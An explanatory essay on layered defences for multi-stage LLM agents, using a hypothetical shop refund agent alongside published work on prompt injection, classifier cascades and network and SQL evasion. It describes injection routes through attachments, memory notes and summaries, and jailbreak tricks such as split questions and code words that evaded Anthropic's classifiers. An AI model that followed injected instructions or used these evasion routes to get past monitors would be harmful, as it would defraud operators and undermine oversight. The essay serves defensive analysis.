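# Defence in depth in multi-stage LLM agents: what happens when each stage assumes earlier stages have filtered its input

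## Multi-stage agents and layered defence

An LLM agent is software in which a large language model (LLM) decides what to do next and other programs carry it out, such as by searching, reading files, sending messages or moving money. Defence in depth means placing several protections against the same harm, so that if one fails, another can still stop it. Developers often build an agent as a chain of steps, put security checks at some points in the chain, and call the result defence in depth. Whether the checks provide it depends on what the designers of each step assumed earlier steps had removed, and diagrams of the system seldom record those assumptions.

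*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop a typical agent runs. The model receives the developer's instructions and the user's request. It may fetch documents and reason about a plan, and then it writes a tool call, which is text naming a function and the values to give it. Ordinary software executes the function and appends the result to the model's input, and the loop begins again. Most systems divide this work among several components. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones (an intake for observations, a planner, a memory, a tool executor and an output interface) and adds that failures often cross the boundaries between them.

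### A shop's support agent

Consider an online shop whose support agent has six parts:

- an intake filter, which reads the text of the customer's message and blocks it if it looks like an attack;
- a planner, a language model that reads the message and any saved notes about the customer and decides what should happen;
- a worker, also a language model, which looks up orders, opens attachments and sends the planner a summary;
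- a memory, which keeps notes from one conversation to the next;
- a refund step, which takes an order number and an amount from the planner and pays the money;
- a reply check, which reads the outgoing message and blocks it if, say, it contains another customer's address.

The intake filter and the reply check are checks, which inspect content and can block it. The other four parts are stages, which take input, do some work and pass the output on. A handoff is any point where one part passes content or control to another.

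In an ordinary case, a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and attaches the delivery note. The filter passes the message. The planner assigns the worker to find the order and read the note, the worker returns that the two match, and the planner triggers the refund step to pay £40. The memory stores a line about the refund, and the reply check approves a confirmation to the customer.

### Instructions and data in one stream

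When the worker opens that delivery note, the note's text joins the developer's instructions in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares the resulting problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop that attack completely with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and supply the user's text as a separate value that the database never interprets as a command. A language model has no equivalent of that separate value, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection as completely.

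Model providers wrap the operator's instructions, the user's messages and tool results in role tags, and train models to rank the operator above the user and the user above tool results. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that several models' internal representation of who is speaking follows how a passage sounds more closely than the tag around it.

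The marks of where text came from are unreliable even when nobody is attacking. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless but incompatible instructions, such as two different ways to capitalise a field name. They kept the wording fixed and varied only how each instruction arrived: from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result or a saved memory note. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model. When the instructions came in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. When an operator's policy at the very top conflicted with later instructions, every Qwen model followed the later ones in most cases, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy, at least when they acted at all.

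These results don't estimate how often an attack works, because the conflicts were benign and the models were not the leading commercial ones. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. So if the shop's worker follows the wrong line, the summary that reaches the planner will probably look normal.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how pessimistic to be. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other organisations, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get round defences that rely on the model to maintain the separation. It proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing the rules outside it. Syed and colleagues make the milder claim that existing defences reduce the risk without removing it, and they warn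 that the studies behind those defences use different agents, attacks and definitions of success. Even the milder claim justifies asking what happens after a defence fails.

### Three ways in

Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* defines it by the attempt, so an injection that the model ignores still counts, and we can ask what share of injections succeed.

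An attacker can reach the shop's agent through the customer's message, for example by telling it to ignore its rules and refund an order that never existed. This is direct injection, because the instruction comes from the user. Wang and colleagues note that work on agents generally treats the user's prompt as trusted, which is reasonable for a personal assistant but not here, where the user may be anyone online.

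The attachment is another route for injection, which is indirect here because the instruction arrives in a document that the model reads as part of its task. David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview. In the shop, the hidden line is in the delivery note. The customer who forwards the note may have written the line or may not know it exists.

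The third route is through the memory. Suppose the worker reads a poisoned attachment in March, and its summary, which includes the attack's malicious content (the payload), goes into the saved notes. In May the same customer asks an innocent question, and the planner reads the payload as one of the shop's own notes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a similar flaw in the ChatGPT app for macOS, which let a malicious document or website plant instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text.

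The shop's intake filter reads the text of today's message. Of the three routes it covers one.

### Counting a check's errors

A check can fail by letting an attack through or by blocking harmless input. Suppose the intake filter processes 1,000 messages in one month, 40 of which contain an injection.

The filter blocks 36 of the 40 attacks, so its miss rate, the share of attacks that a check lets through, is 4/40, or 10%. It also blocks 24 of the 960 ordinary messages, a false alarm rate of 24/960, or 2.5%. Still, 24 of the 60 messages it blocks come from honest customers. If the shop makes the filter stricter, it will miss fewer attacks but usually block more honest customers.

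The attack success rate is the share of all attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system. Suppose the planner ignores two of the four missed injections and the other two end in a fraudulent refund. Ten more attacks arrive that month in attachments to harmless messages, and five of them succeed. The attack success rate is then (2 + 5)/50, or 14%. This is higher than the filter's 10% miss rate, even though the planner resisted half of the attacks that reached it, because the miss rate covers only attacks in message text and excludes the ten in attachments.

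A miss rate also depends on the attacks used to measure it. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to reword the same demand. The shop's 10% describes last month's attackers, so it is weak evidence of how often an adaptive attacker would succeed, since that attacker keeps changing the attack in response to the defences until something passes.

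Every check also takes time and money. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, measuring the attack success rate and the agent's usefulness and running cost. No defence did well on security, usefulness and speed at once. Some of the stricter ones tripled the cost, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. So the shop has a commercial reason not to put a full check in front of every stage.

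### What defence in depth promises

Defence in depth is much older than agents. In military use it means holding several lines, so that an enemy who breaks through the first still faces the others. Nuclear engineers adopted it for reactors, where plant staff try to prevent fires, install equipment to detect and put out those that start anyway, and make sure that a fire that keeps burning cannot stop the reactor from shutting down safely. The US National Security Agency promoted it as a general approach to protecting information systems.

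In the shop, defence in depth should mean that another layer stops the 4 attacks that got past the intake filter. If a second filter also misses 10% of attacks, independently of the first, about 1% get past both. But if the second filter is a copy of the first, it misses the same 4 attacks, and 10% still get through. Defence in depth therefore depends on the layers failing on different attacks. This condition is explicit in American nuclear guidance, under which operators who change a plant should keep its barriers independent and look for new causes that could defeat several of them together.

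The best-known picture of layered defence comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compares the defences of a hospital or a power station to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (Reason, 2000). Each slice has holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, and an accident happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Some holes come from people's actions at the time. Others come from what Reason calls latent conditions, which are decisions by designers and managers that can lie dormant for years until something triggers them. He adds that people can find and repair latent conditions before anything goes wrong, which they can't do with slips made in the moment.

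The Swiss cheese model can make layered defences look safer than they are. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a page from the US federal agency for healthcare research, notes that the holes look independent in the picture but may not be. Its example is surgery on the wrong side of the body. A hospital may require staff to label X-rays, the surgeon to sign the correct site when first meeting the patient, and someone to check the record and signature again in the operating room. In an emergency, haste can make all these safeguards fail together, and AHRQ considers such shared failures distressingly common in health care.

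Security has to deal with deliberate attackers, a difficulty that hospitals mostly do not have. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes the holes as opening and closing at random, and says that the model emphasises chance rather than deliberate action. Someone who wants a fraudulent refund, however, can try a hundred messages, notice which ones get an answer, and search for the place where the holes already line up.

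### Redundant layers and dependent stages

Suppose the shop buys a second intake filter from a different vendor and runs it after the first. The two filters are redundant layers, because both check the customer's message for injected instructions and either can block it. If the first filter fails, the second still blocks every injection it can detect.

The refund step also comes after the intake filter and looks the same on a diagram, but it doesn't check for injected instructions. Its designer wrote it to pay whatever the planner requests, assuming that every request began as a genuine customer message. It is therefore a dependent stage and adds no further defence against injection. If the intake filter fails, even briefly, the refund step will pay any refund that injected instructions cause the planner to request.

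In Reason's picture a slice is a barrier, so the refund step is not a slice at all. People do lose track of this. Perneger surveyed 85 professionals in healthcare quality and safety who said they knew the model well, and only 72% chose "a barrier that protects patients from harm" as a meaning of the slice. (They volunteered for the survey, so nobody should lean hard on the exact figure.)

A component can also act as a layer against one attack while relying on other components to stop another, so its role has to be assessed for each attack. In AHRQ's surgical example, the last safeguard includes looking at the mark that the surgeon made earlier. If the surgeon signed the wrong knee, checking the mark confirms the mistake, while a fresh look at the medical record could still catch it. Similarly, the shop's planner may use a model whose training helps it resist injections, which makes it a weak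 layer against a crude demand in the customer's message, but it may depend entirely on other components to ensure that a saved note is true.

Relying on an earlier step can be reasonable. Programmers routinely validate input once, at the edge of a system, and let the code behind it assume the input is valid, because repeating every test would be slow. With filters like the shop's, each repeat would also turn away more honest customers. The reliance is safe as long as the earlier step catches what later steps assume it does. When it doesn't, the designer's belief that it does is one of Reason's latent conditions.

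A published design that closely resembles the shop combines both arrangements. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to think of guardrails, its word for checks, as a layered defence. In its example, a customer tells the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Two small language models, a moderation service and a set of fixed rules (length limits, blocklists, pattern matching) all vet that message, so they are redundant layers, at least where their targets overlap. Their combined verdict sets a flag named "is_safe", and in the diagram the refund depends on that flag. If it is positive, the system hands over to a refund agent, which calls the function that starts the refund.

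Elsewhere in the guide, OpenAI recommends rating each tool by risk, pausing for further checks before high-risk functions run, and having a person authorise large refunds. Following all of that advice would give the refund some protection of its own, but a team that copied only the diagram would have several checks on the customer's message and none on the payment.

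## How relying on an earlier check opens a gap

The designer of the shop's refund step assumed that the intake filter had already removed attacks. An upstream assumption like this can hold for some attacks and fail for others, so the team has to sort the attacks into payload classes before it can tell where the assumption fails. A payload class is a group of payloads that share a property that some check depends on, such as their route into the system, their form or their purpose.

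### Sorting attacks into payload classes

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, complains that defenders mostly record injections as verbatim strings, so that two analysts can't agree whether a role-play prompt in a chat window and white text hidden in a CV are the same kind of thing. He splits an injection into seven components instead. Five of them matter most in the shop:

- the delivery vector, which is either direct or indirect;
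- the carrier, the innocent-looking content around the attack, such as a delivery note;
- the concealment, which hides the attack from people or filters, for instance by misspelling or by switching language;
- the payload, the instruction that states what the attacker wants;
- the return channel, by which results reach the attacker, if the attack needs one.

The other two are the context-break and privilege escalation. A context-break is text made to look as if the trusted instructions have ended. Privilege escalation is text that persuades a model not to refuse, or steers an agent into misusing permissions it already has. McHugh records persistence separately because a poisoned note takes effect some time after it enters the system.

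These components affect different checks. The delivery vector determines whether the intake filter reads the attack, and the concealment affects whether the filter recognises it. The payload determines which stage would carry out the attack. The return channel determines whether the reply contains anything for the reply check to detect. A fraudulent refund sends money out through the refund step and needs nothing in the reply, so even a perfect reply check would miss it.

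McHugh wants analysts to label attacks by intent rather than wording, because a model can turn many different sentences into the same tool call. A team that tries fifty phrasings of "refund an order that never existed" in the chat window learns how well its filter handles rewording, but nothing about attacks that arrive in attachments.

McHugh offers the model as a description and leaves to future work how often attacks with a given set of labels succeed. He expects analysts to differ over where one objective ends and the next begins. Three routes, four kinds of concealment and three objectives make 36 classes, so in practice a team has to merge classes that it expects every check to treat alike, and that expectation can be wrong.

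### A coverage matrix for the shop

A coverage matrix sets payload classes against stages and shows which check the team has tested on which class, and with what result. The shop's might look like this, with invented results:

| Payload class | Intake filter | Worker and planner | Memory | Refund step | Reply check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refund, requested in the message | tested, misses 5% | some resistance, untested | not on the route | no check | acts too late |
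| False refund, requested in an attachment or other tool result | never receives it | some resistance, untested | not on the route | no check | acts too late |
| False refund, requested in a stored note | never receives it | some resistance, untested | no check | no check | acts too late |
| Another customer's address, requested by any route | tested on messages only, misses 5% | some resistance, untested | no check | not on the route | tested, misses 2% |

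The attachment and stored-note rows for refunds are coverage gaps because no stage checks for those payloads, although the refund step's designer believed the intake filter did. "Some resistance" refers to the effect of the models' own training, which the shop hasn't measured.

The address row overlaps with the other three because the reply check looks for addresses in outgoing text, however the request came in. A team therefore has to define its classes from what its own checks read, rather than once and for all from a taxonomy.

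### What a second filter buys

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system receives 100 attacks aimed at getting a false refund, with 70 in customers' messages, 20 in tool results (which include the attachments that the worker opens) and 10 in stored notes. The intake filter is better than last month's and misses 5% of the attacks in messages, so it lets through 3.5 of the 70 on average. It never receives the other 30. An average of 33.5 attacks therefore get past the filter, although its test report gives a miss rate of 5%.

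Suppose the team adds a second filter directly after the first. It also misses 5% of attacks, and its errors are fully independent of the first filter's. The number of attacks that get through in messages falls to 70 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.2, and the total falls to about 30.2. Even a perfect second filter would only have reduced the total to 30.

If the team had instead put the new filter where the worker opens attachments, 14.5 attacks (3.5 + 1 + 10) would have got through. This assumes that the filter works as well on delivery notes as on customers' messages, which somebody would have to test. An equally good third filter on the notes would reduce the total to 5.

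More generally, let $n_c$ be the number of attacks in class $c$, and $m_{l,c}$ the miss rate of layer $l$ on that class, which is 1 if the layer never receives the class. If the layers err independently, the expected number of attacks that get past them all is

$$\sum_c n_c \prod_l m_{l,c}.$$

Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so a class that no layer receives contributes all of its attacks however many layers the team adds elsewhere.

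The planner will ignore some of these attacks, so the attack success rate will be below 33.5%. But the split of 70, 20 and 10 describes attackers who haven't studied the shop. Once an adaptive attacker discovers that no filter screens attachments, they will send every payload in an attachment, and the two intake filters will stop none of them.

### Two checks on the same input

Two checks can share the work in several ways, which differ more than they appear to on a diagram. The simplest is to use them as redundant layers, like the shop's two intake filters. A check's recall is the share of attacks it catches, or 1 minus its miss rate. If one check has 90% recall and the other 99%, and they err independently, an attack gets past both with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the pair catches 99.9%.

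The price is that false alarms accumulate. If each check wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, the pair blocks nearly 2%.

It is optimistic to assume that safeguards fail independently, though developers do try to make them more independent. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers that monitor the model, with the stated aim of making the safeguards less correlated.

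### Cascades

In a cascade, a first check that uses little compute screens every input and sends only what it flags to a second check, which uses more compute and makes the final decision. Inputs that aren't flagged skip the second check and go through. With the same invented figures, the first check flags 90% of attacks and the second recognises 99% of those it receives, so the cascade catches 0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1%. A perfect second check would raise this only to 90%.

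The two checks catch 99.9% of attacks when both read every message, but only 89.1% as a cascade. The cascade raises fewer false alarms, because it blocks a legitimate message only if both checks flag it. If each check wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages and their errors are independent, the cascade blocks one legitimate message in 10,000.

Anthropic guards its Claude models against jailbreaks with a cascade of checks. Jailbreaks are prompts that draw out help the developer trained the model to refuse, in this case with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the cascade. In the earlier one, a small language model reads every exchange and sends about 10% of the traffic to a model roughly three times its size. A flag from the small model leads to a second check rather than a refusal,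 so the developers set its threshold low enough to flag "the vast majority" of the examples in their internal red-teaming data, which come from deliberate attacks on the system.

The screen in a cascade can wrongly flag legitimate traffic quite often, but it must flag nearly every attack that the more compute-intensive check exists to catch, including attacks that check would have caught easily. Red-teaming data can only provide evidence of this for attacks that resemble the ones already collected.

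In this case the screen seems to have weakened security only slightly. Human attackers found five serious jailbreaks in 569,000 queries. An attack counted as serious if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues measured almost exactly the same rate for a single large classifier reading everything, though that rate rests on just two successes. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

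The production version replaces the small model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the internal activations Claude already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 55% the probe's and 45% the larger classifier's, so the larger classifier can't decide the outcome alone even when it receives an attack. This version did best overall, with one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts.

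OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, which covers the product's risks and safeguards, describes a fast classifier that decides whether text concerns biology and, if so, sends it to a slower reasoning model that judges whether it is dangerous. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content and measured 96.0%. The reasoning model caught 83.8% on a deliberately hard test set.

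Those two figures come from different test sets, so they can't simply be multiplied to get 80%. The 96.0% also describes biology content in something like ordinary traffic, and a person who disguises a question about a pathogen will probably get past the check more than 4% of the time.

The same card overstates the protection the two tiers provide when it says that an attacker would have to get past the model's refusals and all layers of system protection. Text that the fast classifier doesn't recognise as biology gets past both tiers at once, because the reasoning model never receives it. The attacker may have to do this more than once, since the system scans user messages, tool calls and the final output.

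By 2026 OpenAI had changed both the design and the reporting. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes a screen that, for some of the models, runs several fast classifiers and escalates the text if any of them flags it. Putting more than one check on the same input should raise the screen's recall. The card also reports end-to-end recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity on purposely difficult examples. An end-to-end figure is much more useful than separate figures for each stage, because it includes the attacks that the screen never passed on.

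Google DeepMind found a way to soften the trade-off. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens for requests to help with cyberattacks using a probe with two thresholds. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a prompted language model to decide. In the paper's tests, this combination did better than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of its running cost. A plain cascade can't have higher recall than its expensive check, but this one could in principle, because a high probe score is enough to flag a prompt that the language model would have passed. An attack that scores below the lower threshold still passes without the language model checking it.

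### Dividing the classes between stages

The shop's team might instead give each route its own check, with the intake filter for messages, another filter for whatever the worker opens, and a third for notes. If each filter misses 5% of the attacks on its route, 5 of the 100 attacks get past, as calculated above. Each piece of text goes through only one check, so costs and false alarms stay modest.

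Each class of attack still has only one layer of defence, though. If the filter on notes misses 30% of the attacks it checks, the average miss rate over all 100 attacks rises only to 7.5%, so the monthly report will still look fine even though an attacker who can plant notes gets through 30% of the time.

Division also does badly against attacks that spread themselves across the dividing line. McHugh describes one that worked in an authorised test of a system of several agents managing customer accounts. The text asks one agent to transfer the user to the account manager with an "internal task" attached, and claims that the session is an authorised diagnostic. In place of a customer number it supplies a scrap of SQL, the language of database commands, that makes the search condition true for every row. A detector for manipulative chat would look at the story and a detector for database attacks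 would look at the customer number. As McHugh puts it, each would miss half of the attack. (He is arguing from how the attack is built, and doesn't report running any detectors.)

Measurements from Anthropic support this. Its previous system had one classifier for the user's prompt and a separate one for the model's reply. Attackers got past the prompt classifier by splitting a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and having the model reassemble it. They got past the reply classifier by having the model use code words, such as "food flavourings" for chemical reagents, which look harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt, and the rate of serious jailbreaks fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 queries to 2 in 226,000.

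The factor of two is rough because the two systems guarded different Claude models and two successes are too few for a precise estimate. The combined classifier also cost 50% more to run, which led the developers to look for a cascade. The disguises also made the model less useful to attackers. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under another.

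### How upstream filtering weakens a later check

So far each check's recall has been a fixed number. In a running system, people adjust it, and the earlier checks affect how they adjust it.

In another invented example, a check reads 10,000 messages, 100 of which are attacks. It catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the honest messages, so it raises 90 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and 48% of its alarms are right. If an earlier filter removes 95 of the attacks, the same check raises 4.5 correct alarms on average and still raises 99 false ones, so about 4% of its alarms are right. The person who reviews them now goes through an average of 23 alarms to find one attack.

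That person will probably ask for a looser setting. Almost anyone would accept one that lowered the false alarm rate to 0.1% of honest messages and recall to 60%, because false alarms would drop from 99 to about 10 and the shop would miss only 1.5 more attacks than before.

Then the upstream filter goes down, or its vendor ships a bad update. All 100 attacks reach the later check, which lets 40 through instead of the 10 it would have let through at its old setting. The team had kept the later check as a backup for this kind of failure, but it had become weaker because the upstream filter had worked so well for so long.

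The calculation leaves out two opposing effects. The five attacks that get past the upstream filter are likely to be the harder ones to detect, so the later check will probably catch fewer than 90% of them, which would lower the share of its alarms that are correct even further. But the upstream filter also blocks some honest messages that look odd, so the later check raises fewer false alarms.

OpenAI's published figures show a developer keeping its checks strict despite the incentive to loosen them. In the tests in the ChatGPT agent card, 73.7% of the fast classifier's flags and 64.7% of the reasoning model's were correct. OpenAI says it accepted this many false flags to catch more dangerous conversations. The 64.7% figure comes from a test set that the developers filled with dangerous and borderline cases. Such cases are presumably much rarer in real traffic, so a smaller share of the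 reasoning model's flags would be correct there, as in the shop example.

Anthropic's developers avoided one version of the problem in the earlier cascade by setting the larger classifier's threshold independently of the screen in front of it. They chose the threshold so that the classifier, running on its own, would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

### A check trained on filtered traffic

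A related problem arises if the team trains the later check on the traffic logged at that stage. Those logs contain only messages that passed the upstream filter, so they include almost no crude attacks, and the later check has little chance to learn to recognise them. It may still do very well in tests on more of the same logs. If the filter fails, the later check will receive large numbers of these attacks, which are considered easy to catch but were almost absent from its training data.

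It is hard to say how bad this gets. The nearest evidence is about a different kind of mismatch. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, and the existing designs did poorly. Some probes average their scores over the whole text, which dilutes the effect of a harmful passage in a long document. Others raised too many false alarms on long inputs. The researchers left long prompts out of the training data because including them raised the cost of training more than tenfold.

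New designs that rely on the highest-scoring parts of the text, instead of averaging over the whole, fixed much of the problem with length. Broad generalisation also needed more varied training data. The study shows that a check can do well on the kind of input it was built from and fail on another kind that its developers knew it would meet. The study had no upstream filter, so it doesn't show that training a check on filtered data ruins it.

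The remedy takes little work if the team plans for it early. The shop can keep the messages the intake filter blocks and train and test the later check on those too.

### How text loses its origin

Some gaps open even when every stage works as intended, because stages rewrite what they pass on. Suppose an attacker hides a line in the delivery note saying that head office has pre-approved refunds on this order. The worker reads the note, looks up the order, and sends the planner this message: "Delivery note matches the order. Refund approved in advance by head office."

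The worker's summary omits the white-on-white lettering and any odd phrasing that a filter might have matched. The tag that marked the text as a tool result is also gone, because the planner receives the summary as a message from the worker. The false claim remains, now in clean prose and attributed to the worker. In McHugh's terms, the summary changes the wording but preserves the intent. He advises labelling by intent because filters that match wording fail in such cases.

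Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure to keep directives separate from data "instruction boundary collapse". When a model reads raw attachments, a tag at least marks that boundary, but the summary has no such tag. Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on how a passage sounds than on the tag around it, which suggests that the planner will treat a sentence in the worker's voice as the worker's own.

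If the memory then stores the summary, the payload becomes a stored note, as the poisoned attachment from March did. The team could not infer from a filter's success on attachments how well it would do on the note. The filter would have to detect a false business record that reads exactly like a true one, which would require checking the record with head office rather than reading it more carefully.

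A summarising stage will also remove some attacks by accident, because a worker that condenses a long document may drop the hidden line. The shop shouldn't count this as a layer of defence, since an attacker can reword the line until the summary keeps it.

The obvious fix is to keep provenance, a record of where each statement came from, attached to the text as it moves, but this record may be wrong if the worker has to write it. The worker has read the attack, which could also affect which sentences it labels as coming from the attachment.

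### When relying on an earlier check is sound

A full set of checks in front of every stage, which a cautious team might want, would block more honest customers and slow the agent down. The shop's filter blocked 2.5% of honest messages last month. If six such checks ran in a row and their false alarms were independent, they would stop about 14% of honest customers (1 − 0.975⁶) at some stage. If each check takes 0.3 seconds (an invented figure), the six add almost two seconds to every pass through the chain, and an agent that calls several tools makes several passes.

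Large developers face the same costs. Kramár and colleagues point out that using an equally capable language model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of running the service. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its use. Their final cascade refused 0.05% of live traffic in a month-long trial and cost about a fortieth as much as the single large classifier. Letting one check depend on another did much to make this protection affordable.

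A later stage can reasonably rely on an earlier check when all the content it receives has passed through that check, nothing rewrites the content afterwards, and the team has measured the check on the classes of input that the later stage can't handle. For example, if the shop's intake form verifies that order numbers have eight digits and is their only source, later stages don't need to repeat the check. The refund step's reliance on the intake filter fails the first condition because attachments and notes reach the planner without passing through the filter.

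Whether a second filter is worth buying also depends on the damage from a miss. Suppose attachments and notes had their own checks, so that the only attacks getting through were the 3.5 a month in messages. If the planner acts on half of them and each costs £40, the shop loses about £70 a month. A second filter that turns away honest customers could easily cost more than that, and the shop would then be right not to buy it. But if the refund step will pay any amount, an attacker who gets through once will ask for much more than £40.

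Finally, the team has to find out when the earlier check changes, which is harder if the check belongs to a model provider that can change it without telling the shop. If someone has written down what the team assumes about the check and the test that supported that assumption, the team at least has something to recheck.

OpenAI reasonably relied on earlier testing when it reused its monitors, but this still left a gap. The two-tier system from ChatGPT agent also guarded GPT-5, and OpenAI states in the GPT-5 card that it did no further testing of those components because they were the same models. That is defensible for monitors that read text, but it wouldn't be for a probe, which reads a model's activations. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that such classifiers need separate training for each model.

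OpenAI had outsiders attack the GPT-5 system as a whole. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with unusual access to the monitors' design, found one jailbreak that evaded every layer, and OpenAI said it was patching it. The card doesn't connect the jailbreak with the decision to reuse the monitors, but the component scores carried over from ChatGPT agent didn't reveal it.

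## When the check and the next stage read different things

Suppose the shop's team adds a filter to check attachments before they reach the worker. When a customer sends a delivery note as a PDF, the filter extracts the text and looks for injected instructions, but the worker's model receives each page as an image. If an attacker puts the payload in a picture on the page, the extracted text doesn't contain it and the worker still reads it. The filter misses every payload of this kind even when it is working normally, and it may still do very well in tests on typed notes.

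The filter and the worker are reading different representations of the note. A representation is one form of the content, such as the raw file, the extracted text, the page image or a translation. A mismatch like this can cause a check with a low average miss rate to miss nearly all of one payload class. Conventional software has had the same problem for decades, and three well-documented cases show its causes and what helps.

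### Network monitors

A network intrusion detection system copies the packets passing over a network and searches them for strings found in known attacks. Its designers assume that it can predict what the receiving computer (the host) will do with the same packets.

*Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) explains why that prediction fails. A host may discard a damaged packet, run out of memory, or reassemble overlapping data differently from the monitor. If the host accepts a packet that the monitor ignores, an attacker can hide part of the attack in it. If the monitor accepts packets that the host discards, an attacker can use them to insert junk that breaks up the telltale string in the monitor's copy.

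They tested four popular products, including a general monitoring engine that customers could program to detect attacks. Every test used the same well-known attack on web servers and varied only the packets carrying it. As a control, a real computer received the packets to show whether the attack had arrived intact.

All four products caught the attack when it came in a single packet or one character at a time. Only one caught it when one of those characters arrived out of order. The researchers also split packets into fragments, which any receiving computer has to reassemble. They ran 27 such tests across the four products, and the attack went undetected in all 27.

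This result is less damning than 27 separate faults would be. Ptacek and Newsham warn against treating the number of failed tests as a score, because one bug can fail a whole group of them. One product could reassemble fragments but couldn't match attack strings in data that had arrived in fragments, so a vendor could truthfully have told a buyer that it handled them.

The mismatch also caused false alarms. Three of the products reported attacks in packets that the host had thrown away because of bad checksums (numbers used to detect damage in transit).

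Ptacek and Newsham wanted vendors to test their monitors much more, and to have them raise an alert on very abnormal traffic even when they can't determine its contents. They saw no obvious way to solve some of the problems without giving the monitor a second source of information about what the host had accepted.

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed changing the traffic instead. Their normaliser sits in the path of incoming packets and rewrites anything ambiguous so that it can be read only one way. For example, if two conflicting versions of the same data arrive, it can overwrite the later one with the earlier one. The monitor and the host both receive the rewritten traffic. The researchers identified more than 70 such rewrites.

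Rewriting packets has drawbacks. Each packet carries a limit on how many network hops it may make, and the monitor can't always determine whether a packet with a low limit will reach the host. Raising the limit removes the ambiguity but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on packets expiring along the way. More rewriting takes more memory and slows traffic, and Handley and colleagues found one ambiguity that rewriting couldn't remove.

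They also considered having the monitor follow every possible reading. In their example, eight packets supply two candidate letters for each of four positions in a word, so the monitor has to consider 2⁴ = 16 words. Each further ambiguous position doubles the number, and an attacker can add as many positions as they like.

### Stored data and second-order injection

SQL injection has a delayed form, which depends on programmers assuming that data made safe on entry is safe to use later. Many web applications escape a user's text by adding marks so that the database treats special characters as ordinary ones. The marks work in the command that saves the text, but the database stores the text without them. If another part of the program later builds a command from the stored text without escaping it again, because its programmer trusted data from the company's own database, the special characters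 take effect.

This is second-order SQL injection. The term dates back at least to *New SQL Injection Whitepaper* (Anley, 2002), a mailing-list post announcing a paper that covered the attack. Shezaf (2005), in *SQL injection from within a table*, added that attackers can often use it to get past security filters.

In *Static Detection of Second-Order Vulnerabilities in Web Applications*, Dahse and Holz (2014) looked for the flaw in real software with a program that analyses source code without running it. The program connects each place where an application stores a user's data with the places where it later reads that data, and reports paths on which nothing makes the data safe. It covers SQL injection and other kinds of delayed attack. They found 159 second-order vulnerabilities in six popular applications, two of which academics use to manage conference submissions. In applications that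 earlier researchers had analysed, the program found several critical flaws that their tools had missed.

A count of 159 flaws in code doesn't show how often attackers succeed, and six applications are too few to estimate how common the mistake is. But popular software contained the mistake twelve years after Anley's post.

The remedy is to protect the text wherever the program uses it, for instance by using parameterised queries for stored data as well as fresh input. A check on entry can't do this reliably. The same customer name may end up in a database command, a web page or a file name, each with its own special characters, and the programmer who writes the check may not know about all of them.

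A team can easily make the same mistake with the shop's memory. If the team filters notes when the worker writes them, then lets the planner use them without checking them again, it assumes that text that was harmless to store is also harmless to act on.

### Malware scanners

A scanner on a mail server has to open each attachment to look for viruses, and its developers assume that it reads the file the same way the recipient's software does. Jana and Shmatikov (2012), in *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, call the difference between the two readings a "semantic gap". They exploited it by making scanners mistake one type of file for another or misread a file's internal structure.

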